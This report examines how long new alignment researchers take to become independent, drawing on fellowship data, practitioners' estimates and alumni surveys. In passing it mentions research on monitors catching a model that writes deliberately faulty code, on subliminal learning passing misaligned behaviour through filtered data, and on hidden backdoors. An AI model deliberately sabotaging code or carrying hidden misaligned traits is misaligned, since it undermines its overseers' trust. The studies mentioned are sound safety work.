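# How long new alignment researchers take to become independently productive

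## What is being timed: entry, independence and leadership in alignment research

Alignment research is about making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers the misuse of AI, the security of AI companies and public policy. Most training programmes and surveys report on the wider field. Some alignment researchers run experiments on current models to find risks and ways to reduce them, which takes a lot of programming. Others work on theory, looking for properties that a safe system should have and trying to design algorithms that have them.

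80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, reviewed alignment research as a career in about 2023 and found that the jobs were at large AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), in university groups and at independent nonprofits. Some people also work alone, funded by grants.

The review also suggests why it is hard to say how long new researchers take. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move in from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but it warns that others may need several years to build up their skills, and it says a PhD takes four to six years. These figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. Someone who has moved into the field within a year may still be a long way from running a research project.

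### The usual route in

A newcomer in 2026 typically starts with an introductory course, often from BlueDot, which teaches the basics of AI safety. They then build the machine-learning skills needed for experiments through self-study or a bootcamp. Next they join a fellowship, a programme of some months that pairs newcomers with mentors on a research project. Some fellows continue their project in an extension, or take a second fellowship elsewhere, before finding a job.

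*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts the programmes into a grid with four levels of readiness. The first level contains hackathons, reading groups and self-study, which are open to anyone. The second contains structured introductions such as BlueDot's courses. The third contains programmes that offer a first research project or serious technical training, including SPAR, LASR Labs and the bootcamp ARENA. The fourth contains the most competitive fellowships, including MATS, a large AI safety fellowship that has run since 2021, the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Astra in Berkeley. The grid is approximate, since the author filled it in with the help of an AI model and says individual placements are debatable.

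Even the top-level programmes are short. MATS, whose mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller organisations, runs for ten weeks and is moving to three cohorts a year. OpenAI's new Safety Fellowship runs from mid-September 2026 to early February 2027.

Nobody has to go through every level. On the application page for its Summer 2025 cohort, MATS welcomed people with no AI safety experience. A PhD is another way in. 80,000 Hours describes it as practically the default for people who want to lead research, mainly because doctoral students practise setting and carrying out a research agenda.

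AI safety programmes train many people for such a young field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published material on hiring and training compiled in late April 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research fellowships that year. Its guess for governance programmes is in the mid-hundreds. It also reports that many of the research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That figure comes from the author's own research, which was unpublished at the time, and the author had been in the field for only four months.

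Acceptance rates at individual programmes fall on both sides of 3%. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126 (5.7%) received offers. The figure in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* is Pivotal's estimate for its own fellowship. A rejected applicant commenting on *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Winter 2026 Fellowship* had heard of more than 3,000 applications for 30 places, which would be under 1%, but this is hearsay.

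Many people apply to several fellowships, so a 3% acceptance rate at each one overstates how hard it is to get into at least one. A person who completes two fellowships in a year may also appear twice among the graduates. Most public alumni data comes from MATS, but if it keeps to about 120 fellows per cohort and three cohorts a year, it will train around 360 people annually, or 14 to 18% of the expected total.

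### Four stages, and what research taste has to do with them

80,000 Hours divides researchers into contributors, who carry out research, and research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction. Measuring training time requires a third category, for people who can run a project alone but don't direct anyone, because most discussions of training time are about them.

A researcher's development is better divided into four stages. A supervised contributor produces useful results on a question that a more senior researcher has chosen and scoped. An independent researcher can choose, scope and finish useful projects with little supervision. Independent researchers in this sense need not be self-employed, so a salaried employee of OpenAI can qualify. A research lead directs other researchers' projects and is responsible for their quality. An agenda-setter starts a line of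 research that others then work on.

The order of these stages is less fixed at the senior end. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), a report for MATS by yams, Jones and colleagues, observed that most small safety organisations grow around one founder's ideas. A research lead who joins such an organisation may direct projects for years within the founder's agenda. A theorist who never manages anyone can still start a line of work that many people take up.

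The step from supervised contributor to independent researcher depends mostly on research taste. In its report on late-2025 interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS defines taste as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects appropriately and prioritize well without constant guidance. MATS describes it as perhaps the most essential skill to cultivate and the most elusive.

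Suppose a supervisor asks a newcomer to find out whether a certain monitoring method catches a model that writes deliberately faulty code. She has decided that the question matters and that testing two models will be enough. After three weeks of noisy results, she tells him to drop one branch of the work and pursue another. The newcomer writes all the code and runs every experiment, and may do it very well, but the project doesn't show whether he could have made the supervisor's decisions himself.

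A good fellowship project is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. The people MATS interviewed complained that three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from those who execute well only under close supervision. In ten or twelve weeks, a fellow has time for about one project, usually on a question that a mentor has at least approved. An observer can see how well the fellow works on a good question but learns little about how the fellow would choose the next one.

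Taste seems to develop through making choices repeatedly and getting feedback on them. According to yams and colleagues, experimental researchers acquire it by running a great many experiments and following the wider debate in the field, until they can predict with some confidence how an experiment will turn out. Each result then tests their prediction. Conceptual researchers get much weaker feedback, because many models of how a future superintelligent system would behave cannot yet be checked against data.

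More careful wording won't settle who counts as independent, because people in the field disagree strongly about which approaches will work, as 80,000 Hours notes. Two senior researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same choice of project shows good taste. Employers deal with this by relying on people they trust. MATS found that having worked with a candidate directly, or hearing a strong endorsement from a respected colleague, counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers therefore often begin to treat a researcher as independent when someone with a reputation is willing to vouch for them, which can be well after the researcher becomes able to work independently.

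### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

People move through these stages in different ways. After 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, funders, organisation leaders and others, yams and colleagues defined three types of contributor. MATS was still using these types in its interviews in late 2025.

Iterators are strong experimenters who work in quick succession, mostly on existing agendas, and use each result to choose the next test. Ethan Perez is the report's central example, and Neel Nanda and Chris Olah are others. Connectors create new agendas by linking experiments to a theoretical picture of how advanced AI might behave and using that picture to decide what is worth testing. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger are among the examples. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects. MATS describes its own research managers,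 who guide and coordinate fellows, as amplifiers.

A researcher's type affects how soon their progress becomes visible. Even an inexperienced Iterator can be useful to a team with a backlog of experiments, so Iterators produce results early in the supervised stage and keep producing them. Some never go on to lead a team. An inexperienced Connector tends to contribute little at first, because the work consists of absorbing rival theories and arguing about them with people who know more. Judged by output after a year, Iterators look like faster learners, partly because they are and partly because supervised work relies on the skills they are good at.

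Amplifiers fit the stages least well. They usually learn to manage through ordinary work experience, often outside AI safety, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. Several of the growing organisations in the 2024 interviews wanted collaborative skills most of all in their managers, because their existing leaders could supply the research vision. A manager hired on those terms supports researchers while someone else is responsible for the quality of the research. That manager is not a research lead in the sense above, and may not need to have been an independent researcher first.

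The three types are a convenience, as yams and colleagues acknowledge. Abilities converge with experience, and many senior people don't fit neatly into any of them. The report also summarizes a consensus without counting how many interviewees held each view, so it is better evidence of how employers talk than of how common each type is.

### Cases that strain the definitions

By the definitions above, a fellow whose first paper rests on the mentor's idea is a supervised contributor, however good the paper. AIAF is open about using this arrangement in its eight-week alignment fellowship. The organisation's alignment team supplies the research direction, a research manager works alongside each team of fellows every day, and the fellows aim for a public write-up and, where the results support it, a paper.

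Research done during a fellowship can be very important. Anthropic's fellows studied what they call subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference, provided both share the same base model. The effect also transmits misaligned behaviour, and it persists even when the data is rigorously filtered. Such a finding is a real contribution whoever thought of the question, but a publication list doesn't show who that was. The fellow's next project, chosen with less help, is much better evidence of independence.

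Programmes also use "independent" more loosely. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offers fellows "independent research on a topic of their choice". Each fellow has a supervisor, spends two weeks exploring the subject and then settles on a proposal with the supervisor's input. These fellows have more choice over their research than a typical supervised contributor, but they have not yet shown that they could do it without a supervisor.

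The four stages are a poor fit for an engineer who is valuable for years but never chooses a research question. They would class that engineer as a supervised contributor for a whole career, which should not be read as failure. *AI safety researcher career review*, an older guide, separates researchers, who direct the programme, from engineers, who build the systems and have less say over its goals. When yams and colleagues published their report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, commented that one of the team's main papers would have been impossible without research engineers.

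AI companies also have implementation roles, in which people build safety methods into products without making the products worse in other ways. MATS reports that this work calls for senior engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop. The stages therefore measure who chooses and directs research, and are a poor guide to seniority or usefulness. An average training time that leaves these engineers out describes only the people who became independent, while including them means assigning a date for becoming independent, which they neither did nor aimed to do.

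The opposite case is a self-employed researcher who chooses every question and answers to nobody, but publishes nothing that others use. An independent researcher must also finish *useful* projects, and nothing yet shows that this person has. Original work may go unread for reasons other than quality, since funders in the 2024 interviews preferred proposals on a few established directions to many speculative new ones. But one interviewee said that plenty of "idea guys" in the field do not have very good ideas. Without some outside check, a reader cannot tell whether the work is good but overlooked or simply poor. It is therefore sensible to treat independence as unproven until another researcher builds on the work, or at least examines it closely and finds it sound.

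### Where the clock starts

The start is as hard to define as the finish. It could be a person's first technical training, first introductory course, first day of a fellowship or first research job. For most purposes, the most useful start is the first month of sustained work or study aimed at alignment research. In this report, "entry" means that starting point, and "training lag" means the time from entry to a given stage. Where no stage is named, the lag runs to independence.

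Measuring from the start of a fellowship is convenient because programmes record the date, but it leaves out most of the preparation. In explaining how MATS selects people, yams and colleagues write that picking applicants who are already 90% of the way there is more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch. Fellows on the same programme can also start with very different amounts of experience. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* mentions fellows ranging from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years of experience.

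The choice of what to time matters a lot for an experienced machine-learning researcher who knows little about alignment. She can already scope a project and recognise a dead end, so she is independent in one sense, but she doesn't yet have a view of which questions bear on alignment. If she works on a problem close to her previous work, her old judgement may carry over with little more than some reading. A more conceptual question may take her a good deal longer, since yams and colleagues hold that the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it.

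When MATS scored applicants for the experimental track of its summer 2026 cohort, research skills made up half of the score. MATS multiplied that half by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the chosen mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with full marks for research skills but experience in a distant area would therefore lose a fifth of the maximum total score. The weights are one programme's working guess about how well research ability transfers, and they concern the match with particular mentors rather than knowledge of alignment in general.

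For some people, even the date of entry is unclear. 80,000 Hours notes that much relevant academic work, such as research on hidden backdoors in models, isn't labeled as safety research. If entry means intending to work on alignment, someone who studied backdoors for five years and then joined an alignment team entered when they joined. If it means doing relevant work, they entered five years earlier. Repeat fellowships also make entry hard to date. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a researcher who already had a PhD in an alignment topic and two earlier fellowships, at LASR and MATS. A survey that dated his entry from the latest fellowship would wrongly count him as a beginner.

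An invented career shows the size of the effect. An engineer takes her first machine-learning job in month 0. She takes an evening course on AI safety in month 24, leaves her job to study alignment full time in month 30, and starts a fellowship in month 36. In month 39 she gets her first useful result, on a question from her mentor. She starts a research job in month 45 and finishes the first project she chose and scoped herself in month 57. By month 78 she is directing other people's work. These dates are made up and aren't estimates, but subtracting one milestone's date from another's works the same way for any career.

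| Clock starts at | Months to supervised contributor | Months to independent researcher | Months to research lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine-learning job | 39 | 57 | 78 |
| Evening course | 15 | 33 | 54 |
| Full-time study (entry) | 9 | 27 | 48 |
| Fellowship | 3 | 21 | 42 |
| Research job | already reached | 12 | 33 |

The same woman took three months or six and a half years, depending on what is being timed. A fellowship could truthfully report that she was producing useful research within her first three months. An employer could also truthfully say that she needed another year after being hired before she could work on her own. She never became an agenda-setter, so there is no time to report for that stage.

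## How long each stage takes: practitioners' estimates and individual histories

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models. He gives one of the most detailed timetables for a newcomer's first months. His figures are judgements rather than measurements, but he has watched many people start, and he had supervised more than 20 papers by the time he wrote *How I Think About My Research Process*.

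### Nanda's timetable for interpretability

As of September 2025, Nanda recommends spending no more than a full working month, about 200 hours, on the basics. This assumes the newcomer already knows basic Python and introductory machine learning. In that time, the newcomer builds a small language model from scratch and learns the main techniques well enough to code them. Nanda warns against spending months reading papers before writing any code, a mistake he sees among academic types.

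The newcomer then spends two to four weeks on mini-projects, each lasting one to five days. They might repeat a published result and then try the same method on a different model. These projects are for practice, so the ideas don't need to be original and the results don't need to be made public.

The newcomer then moves gradually to bigger projects, working in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint, they review what they learned and decide whether to continue. Nanda advises switching projects by default unless the current one looks truly promising. A good project eventually grows into longer work.

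Someone who keeps to this schedule starts on serious projects after six to eight weeks of preparation. Nanda doesn't say how long the period of sprints should last, though that is when a person would become independent. He also cautions that most industry labs expect much stronger engineering skills than his plan teaches, and that those skills take much longer to gain.

Nanda puts research taste last because researchers get feedback on it most slowly. They learn within minutes or hours whether their code works. Feedback on their understanding of concepts and their write-ups takes days, feedback on a decision to continue or abandon a line of work takes weeks, and feedback on a research idea can take months. A newcomer who ran one experiment every working day and tested one new project idea every three months would have feedback on about 250 experiments and four ideas after a year.

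He therefore tells beginners to get their research questions from a mentor or by extending an existing paper, and to learn the faster skills first. He also warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they can recognise a bad one, and that others can mistake this confidence for taste. Researchers can learn a little faster through exercises such as explaining a mentor's view back to the mentor and asking for corrections.

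Nanda says that people entirely new to interpretability often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months of joining his group at MATS, where they have weekly check-ins. This is good evidence that selected newcomers can contribute under supervision within months. It is much weaker evidence of how soon they can work independently, since he considers telling fellows when to change direction one of the most valuable things he does for them.

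Nanda himself went from joining DeepMind to leading its interpretability team in at most two and a half years. He was working independently and about to join the company when AXRP (2023), a podcast about research on AI risk, interviewed him in February 2023, and he was running the team by July 2025. He did not have a PhD, but he had co-written influential papers before he joined.

### What other practitioners estimate

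John Wentworth studies the theory of agency (how goal-directed systems work) and lives on research grants. By "independent" he means self-employed, but he also expects independent researchers to set their own agenda, which is close to how this report uses the word.

Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things over the following year and received his first alignment grant in late 2019. He guesses that someone with his 2018 background who knew from the start that they wanted to enter the field would need only a few months to get a grant. That background is a lot to assume. He never went to graduate school, but he says his undergraduate courses looked much like a PhD programme, and he had been writing about agency before he quit. A grant also shows only that a funder believed in the plan, and the research still has to be done.

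Another grant-funded researcher, replying to Wentworth, described a slower start. He took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019 alongside a full-time job and children. His first original ideas were bad, so he found others and blogged about them for about a year. He began looking for funding around June 2020, and the first fund he applied to turned him down. He received an offer from elsewhere a few months later, well over 15 months after he started.

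80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, the career review that gave the earlier range of "less than a year" to "several years", also describes how close some applicants already are to being ready for the work. Google DeepMind's safety team told research engineering applicants that it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview someone who could, with a few weeks' work, write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. These tests measure how fast a person can do a job they already understand, and reaching that level can take far longer.

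A self-study plan for research engineers, written around 2022, has seven levels, running from an introduction to AI safety through programming and machine learning to original experiments. The student who wrote it guesses that each level takes at least 100 to 200 hours, for a total of at least 700 to 1,400 hours. That is 16 to 32 months at 10 hours a week, or four to eight months at 40 hours a week. He wasn't yet a research engineer himself and had mostly distilled other people's advice.

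The most optimistic figures come from career advisers. Matt Beard of 80,000 Hours, who has spoken with hundreds of people who want to work on AI risk, thinks that efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can switch to it within three months. Qureshi recommends this advice alongside a plan by Beard's colleague Benjamin Todd for moving into AI risk work "in months". Beard and Todd are discussing all kinds of work on AI risk, including policy and operations. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, an engineer recalls expecting to need a few years but finding a policy job three months after leaving software. Getting a job comes much earlier than becoming independent in research, and the job market for policy is different from the one for research.

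Practitioners say less about when people start to lead. 80,000 Hours describes promotion from a contributor role as well as the PhD route, but gives a number of years only for the PhD. It also notes that the boundary between contributor and lead roles is blurring at some large labs.

### Eight months to a workshop paper

One independent AI security researcher gives an unusually exact timeline for a first accepted paper: two weeks checking that the idea was feasible, four months building the system and collecting results, and another four months writing. A workshop on machine learning security at the ACNS 2026 conference accepted the paper. The researcher had one collaborator, also independent, and got strategic advice from people in entirely different fields.

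This paper is better evidence of independence than many fellowship papers, because the pair chose and finished the project without a supervisor in the field. But it is only one paper at a small workshop, and the author describes the contribution as modest.

The eight months also leave out the author's earlier efforts, which included a BlueDot course, attempts abandoned whenever they became difficult, and an economics paper, far outside the author's field, that the *Berkeley Economic Review* rejected. An estimate of the training lag would have to include that earlier period, but the author doesn't say how long it lasted.

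The author spent half of the project writing and admits to making mistakes during that time. A mentor might have shortened the writing time. The author's forecasts also suggest that a mentor could have helped, since the author gave the accepted paper a 70% chance of rejection and the rejected economics paper a 65% chance of acceptance. Two papers are too few to show how well someone predicts, but they illustrate how hard it is to judge one's own work with little outside feedback.

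The author disagrees with Nanda about switching projects. Nanda's default is to move on after a week or two, but the author made progress only after committing to one problem and working through the failures. The two pieces of advice may be useful at different times. Switching often helps a beginner practise the whole research cycle, but someone who switches whenever the work gets hard never learns to finish a project.

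### Four years without reaching independence

Richard Möhn, a software developer in southern Japan, tried to become an alignment researcher from April 2016 to March 2020. When he gave up, he published a dated record of the attempt in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020).

He began as a research student at Kagoshima University, where he experimented with interrupting AI systems while they learn by trial and error. He also spent much of that year looking for a job or internship at an alignment organisation. From April 2017 he supported himself with part-time work. He started programming a planning algorithm, hoping that one organisation would hire him, then spent several months helping people earn money for charity. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a research organisation. It didn't hire him, but he improved some of its software anyway.

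Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. That was less than a fifth of the four years. Möhn wrote more software, drew up 23 possible research projects, chose one and ran experiments. He also studied the basics of machine learning for the third time. Two funds rejected his applications for further money. The AI Safety Camp, a research programme, accepted him and picked his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find funding for the months it would take.

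Möhn blamed several things. His results weren't obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young alignment researchers. He lived far from where those researchers meet and didn't want to move for family reasons. He also wasted time, a problem he says he fixed only in the final months.

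His explanation changed after he left. Later in March 2020 he wrote that his biggest strategic mistake had been pursuing results and jobs from the beginning instead of spending 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning. By December he thought doing projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area. He had kept starting from scratch, so what he learned on one project helped little with the next. He also wondered whether he should have worked on programming languages, which already interested him.

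It's hard to know which explanation is right, because weak results made funding harder to get, and a shortage of funded time made the results harder to improve. Möhn might have needed both more funding and more focus. His later point about projects fits the experience of the workshop author, who also blames jumping between ideas. It doesn't necessarily contradict Nanda, whose short sprints are all in interpretability and practice the same techniques.

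Möhn never reported becoming independent, so four years is not an estimate of how long he needed. If he had continued, he might have needed five years or ten, or never got there. An average of only the successful careers leaves out people like him and is therefore too low. Most published advice has the same weakness, because newcomers ask the people who succeeded.

### The durations side by side

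The estimates differ in their start and end points at least as much as in their length.

| Source | Start | End | Time | Basis | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Basic Python and machine learning | Ready for practice projects | Up to 1 month, full time | Experience as a mentor | 2025 |
| Neel Nanda | Ready for practice projects | Starting on larger projects | 2–4 weeks | Experience as a mentor | 2025 |
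| Neel Nanda | Joining his MATS group, new to interpretability | Top conference paper, with a mentor | "A few months", often | Experience as a mentor | 2025 |
| John Wentworth | Leaving his job | First grant | About 1 year | Own history | 2018–2019 |
| John Wentworth | Deciding to enter, with his 2018 background | First grant | A few months | Guess | About 2021 |
| Hobbyist replying to Wentworth | Taking up alignment part time | Grant offer | Well over 15 months | Own history | From 2019 |
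| 80,000 Hours | Another quantitative field | Moving into AI safety | Sometimes under 1 year | Observation of exceptional people | About 2023 |
| 80,000 Hours | Needing to build skills | Ready to apply for roles | Possibly several years | Judgement | About 2023 |
| 80,000 Hours | Starting a PhD | Finishing it | 4–6 years | General figure | About 2023 |
| Research engineering study plan | Beginner | Running original experiments | 700–1,400 hours | Guess by a student | About 2022 |
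| Matt Beard | Many backgrounds | Pivot into AI safety of any kind | 3 months | Experience as an adviser | By 2026 |
| Workshop author | Starting one project | Accepted workshop paper | About 8 months | Own history | 2026 |
| rmoehn | Becoming a research student | Giving up | About 4 years | Own history | 2016–2020 |

None of the rows comes from a survey or measures the whole period from entry to independence. The workshop author's row is the closest to a researcher choosing, scoping and finishing a project alone, but it leaves out the preparation. Nanda's rows cover only the preparation. Adding them together gives about ten months, which is plausible for someone with a good background whose first serious project works. It would be a poor forecast for a typical entrant because it allows for no failed projects, rejected applications or gaps in funding.

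### Why the times differ so much

Prior research experience probably saves the most time, because it shortens the slowest part of the training. Someone who has already chosen several projects and seen them succeed or fail doesn't need to learn from scratch what a promising result looks like. Nanda still warns researchers from other fields to expect to relearn some of their instincts for interpretability, but he hopes they will do so faster than beginners.

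Engineering skill matters more for reaching the supervised stage than for leading research. 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for contributor roles right away, even without a machine-learning background, so they can reach that stage very quickly. They may then stay there, because leading research calls for research taste and theoretical understanding more than programming. Engineering speed still helps indirectly, since someone who can run experiments in an afternoon can learn from more of them.

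The type of project also affects how quickly researchers get feedback. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, an independent engineer recommends starting with projects that take one or two months, not six or more, and having senior researchers or the community approve them first. One reason is that a large company may publish something similar within weeks. Short projects also let a newcomer make more choices per year, since she can finish six two-month projects in that time but only one eight-month project before starting another.

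Theoretical researchers have the hardest time getting feedback. tsvibt had spent about a decade on what he considers the central problem in aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, when he wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He argues that the most important questions are also the hardest to explain to outsiders, so people who work on them are less likely to get funding, mentors and collaborators. He also thinks nobody is close to knowing how to find a solution, so newcomers can't learn from an agreed set of good answers.

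He does suggest one way to learn faster, which is to propose a design for a safe and useful AGI, look for the fundamental reason it can't work, and repeat this many times. An argument can rule out a proposal in days, well before anyone could build it. The method trains people to reject bad ideas, but surviving this kind of criticism is weaker evidence for a proposal than surviving an experiment, because the critic may have missed a flaw.

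tsvibt's decade is how long he has worked on an unsolved problem, not how long a theorist needs to become independent. A theorist can choose and finish useful projects long before the central problem is solved, and Wentworth was winning grants within a year or so. Theory probably takes longer to learn, but much of the gap between "a few months" and "a decade" comes from comparing different achievements.

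Money determines how much of each year goes into training. A newcomer who trains 10 hours a week takes four times as long to put in the same hours as one who trains 40. Uncertainty also slows newcomers down, as Möhn's attempts to impress particular employers show. Wentworth spent about a day writing a grant application and waited about a month to hear back, but he was good at getting grants. A rejected applicant may have to return to paid work and stop their research.

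The limited supply of mentors also makes these times vary more. *AGI safety career advice* calls alignment "mentorship-constrained" and urges people with little research experience to find the best mentor they can, even outside alignment. A beginner who trains in another field first may appear to enter alignment late, even though they have already been learning the hardest skill.

### Comparison with other sciences

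Researchers in other sciences expect independence to take years. A PhD, which trains people in much the same skill, takes four to six years according to 80,000 Hours. Many graduates then work under someone else as postdoctoral researchers. American biomedical scientists are typically in their early forties when they win their first major grant from the National Institutes of Health as lead investigator. Someone who started a PhD at 24 and won such a grant at 42 would have taken 18 years.

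These figures don't show that an alignment researcher who becomes independent in two or three years is unusually fast, or that they aren't really independent. A first major grant usually means that the scientist runs a laboratory and employs people, which is closer to the research lead stage. Its timing also depends on how many people compete for the money and how cautious the funder is. Many biologists could run their own projects years before anyone pays them to do so.

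The length of a doctorate is a better comparison, but still a loose one, because a doctorate includes courses, teaching and a thesis, and some students can work independently well before they graduate. In a reply to Wentworth's advice, a seventh-year doctoral student suggested treating only the first couple of years as preparation and doing the real work after that, and Wentworth strongly agreed. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* likewise says it can be worth starting a PhD without finishing it.

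People may train faster in a young empirical field like alignment than in a mature science. Many experiments take minutes or hours, with no animals to breed or instruments to build. The literature is short, and a newcomer can reach an open question in weeks. But alignment has fewer settled methods than a mature science, and fewer experienced supervisors who can tell a student early that an idea won't work. A beginner may therefore reach open questions sooner but take longer to learn which ones are worth pursuing.

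The starting points differ too. A doctoral student in biology usually learns to do research during the doctorate. Many people who enter alignment have already learned this in physics or machine learning, and the training lag leaves those years out. A fair comparison would count all the years spent learning to do research, in any field.

### Three worked timelines

The following timelines run from entering the field to finishing a first project that the researcher chose, scoped and carried out with little supervision. They assume full-time work in an empirical area such as interpretability, and that the project turns out to be useful. The undergraduate has just finished a computer science degree and knows some machine learning. The software engineer programs well but is new to machine learning. The PhD graduate has recently finished a machine-learning doctorate on a subject unrelated to safety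 and already has a salary or grant.

| Step | Undergraduate (months) | Software engineer (months) | Machine-learning PhD (months) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the basics | 1 | 4–7 | 1 | Nanda; for the engineer, the study plan without its programming level |
| Practice projects | 1 | included above | 1 | Nanda's upper limit |
| A small project to show mentors | 2 | 2 | – | *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* |
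| Applying and waiting | 3 | 3 | – | Assumption |
| Fellowship | 3 | 3 | – | MATS's ten weeks, rounded up |
| Further supervised work | 12 | 12 | – | Assumption |
| Adapting research judgement to alignment | – | – | 0–6 | Assumption |
| Choosing and finishing a project | 8 | 8 | 8 | The workshop author's history, rounded |
| **Total** | **30** | **32–35** | **10–16** | |

If the fellowship goes well, the undergraduate becomes a supervised contributor around month 10 and the engineer between months 12 and 15. A strong engineer could reach that stage much sooner by skipping the fellowship and going straight into a contributor role, but she would probably still need a long period of supervised work before she could choose good projects herself.

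That period is the weakest part of the calculation, because its 12-month length is an assumption and no estimate in the previous table measures it. The undergraduate's total would fall to 24 months if she needed only six months for this period, and rise to 42 if she needed two years. A more precise figure for learning the basics would change her total very little by comparison.

If the engineer studied part time, at 10 hours a week, her first step would take 14 to 28 months and her total would be 42 to 56 months, even if she worked full time after that. The undergraduate's timeline assumes that a fellowship accepts her on the first attempt, which is optimistic given how few applicants get in. If she has to wait four months for the next cohort, her total becomes 34 months.

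She could also take the academic route. 80,000 Hours says that getting into a machine-learning PhD may require a year or two as a research assistant, so finishing the degree could take five to eight years altogether. She might become independent well before the end and could do useful alignment work along the way.

The PhD graduate has the shortest timeline because most of her training happened before the period being counted. If her doctorate took four to six years, including it would raise her total from 10–16 months to 58–88 months, the longest of the three.

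## What programme alumni data show, and what they cannot show

The timelines above assume that a researcher does 12 months of supervised work between finishing a fellowship and starting a first self-chosen project. Fellowship alumni could say how long that period lasted for them. Several programmes survey their alumni, but mainly about jobs and papers. None of the programmes discussed here has published the dates on which its alumni first chose and finished projects of their own.

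### Jobs and papers among MATS alumni

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control (keeping an AI system from causing harm even if it is misaligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research "independently", which here seems to mean without an employer. Some respondents had left MATS more than two years earlier and others less than a year, so the percentages don't describe any particular point in a career.

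The survey also found that 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where a lot of alignment research appears, and 45% had written one. These posts can be very good research, but they don't have to pass peer review.

MATS asked alumni what difference the programme had made to these publications. Ten percent said it brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. This is the closest any of the surveys comes to a direct estimate of time saved. The answers don't give an average, because 78% said the publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, and a paper that would never have appeared has no delay to measure. They also cover only time to publication, which a mentor can shorten by supplying a good question without making the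 fellow any quicker at finding good questions.

Many fellows stay on for an extension, in which they see their mentors less often and have more freedom. MATS followed 36 fellows who did this between April and July 2024. Most had only begun to make progress during the ten-week main programme and were far from publishable results. About 75% went on to publish something, counting papers, forum posts and code.

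Five months after the extension ended, and nearly a year after the main programme began, 18 of the 36 described their careers. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety. Six (33%) were doing independent research, four (22%) were pursuing a PhD, and three (17%) hadn't found paid work. Many had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and then did.

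The write-up of these results is inconsistent in places. In the summary, 6% of respondents are at technical safety organisations, but in the main text about 17% are at established organisations. With 18 respondents, that is the difference between one person and three. The summary also gives 57% as the share of published work that a conference accepted, which would mean about 43% of the cohort had a conference paper. The main text instead gives 57% as the share of the whole cohort that published a peer-reviewed paper.

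These fellows were a strong group, since MATS had selected them for the main programme and then accepted 36 of the 50 who applied for the extension. Even so, few had settled into research jobs a year after they started. This makes assuming a year of supervised work after a fellowship look reasonable, and perhaps optimistic, but it doesn't test that assumption, because someone without an employer may be fully capable of independent research or may just be waiting for a job offer.

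When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS gave a higher figure, saying that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. It had trained 446 fellows by then. In another notice for the same programme, MATS applied the 80% only to alumni who graduated before 2025. The narrower claim is more believable because it excludes recent graduates, who might still be looking for work. The figure also covers security and governance, so it is an upper limit on the share doing alignment research.

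### How much the missing replies matter

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, counting both employed and independent researchers. But 54% of alumni didn't reply, so the respondents known to be working on alignment made up about 36% of all alumni. The true share was between about 36%, if no non-respondents were working on alignment, and 90%, if all of them were.

| Group | Share of all alumni | Approximate number |
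|---|---|---|
| Replied, working on alignment | 36% | 56 |
| Replied, doing something else | 10% | 16 |
| Didn't reply | 54% | 85 |

The same calculation puts the share who had published between 31% and 85%.

The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme. Alumni who are doing well and liked the programme have more reason to answer, while those who left the field after a bad experience may ignore the email. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely as respondents to be working on alignment, the overall share would be about 57%. That assumption is a guess, and 57% could be too low, since people with demanding research jobs ignore surveys too.

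The gap between the lowest and highest possible figures equals the share of people who didn't reply. Surveying more people narrows the gap only if a larger proportion of them reply. For the 2024 extension, where half the group replied, the share working full time on AI safety could be between 31% and 81%. A larger MATS survey in the third quarter of 2025 received 123 replies. If MATS sent it to nearly all of its 446 fellows, about 28% replied and the gap is about 72 percentage points.

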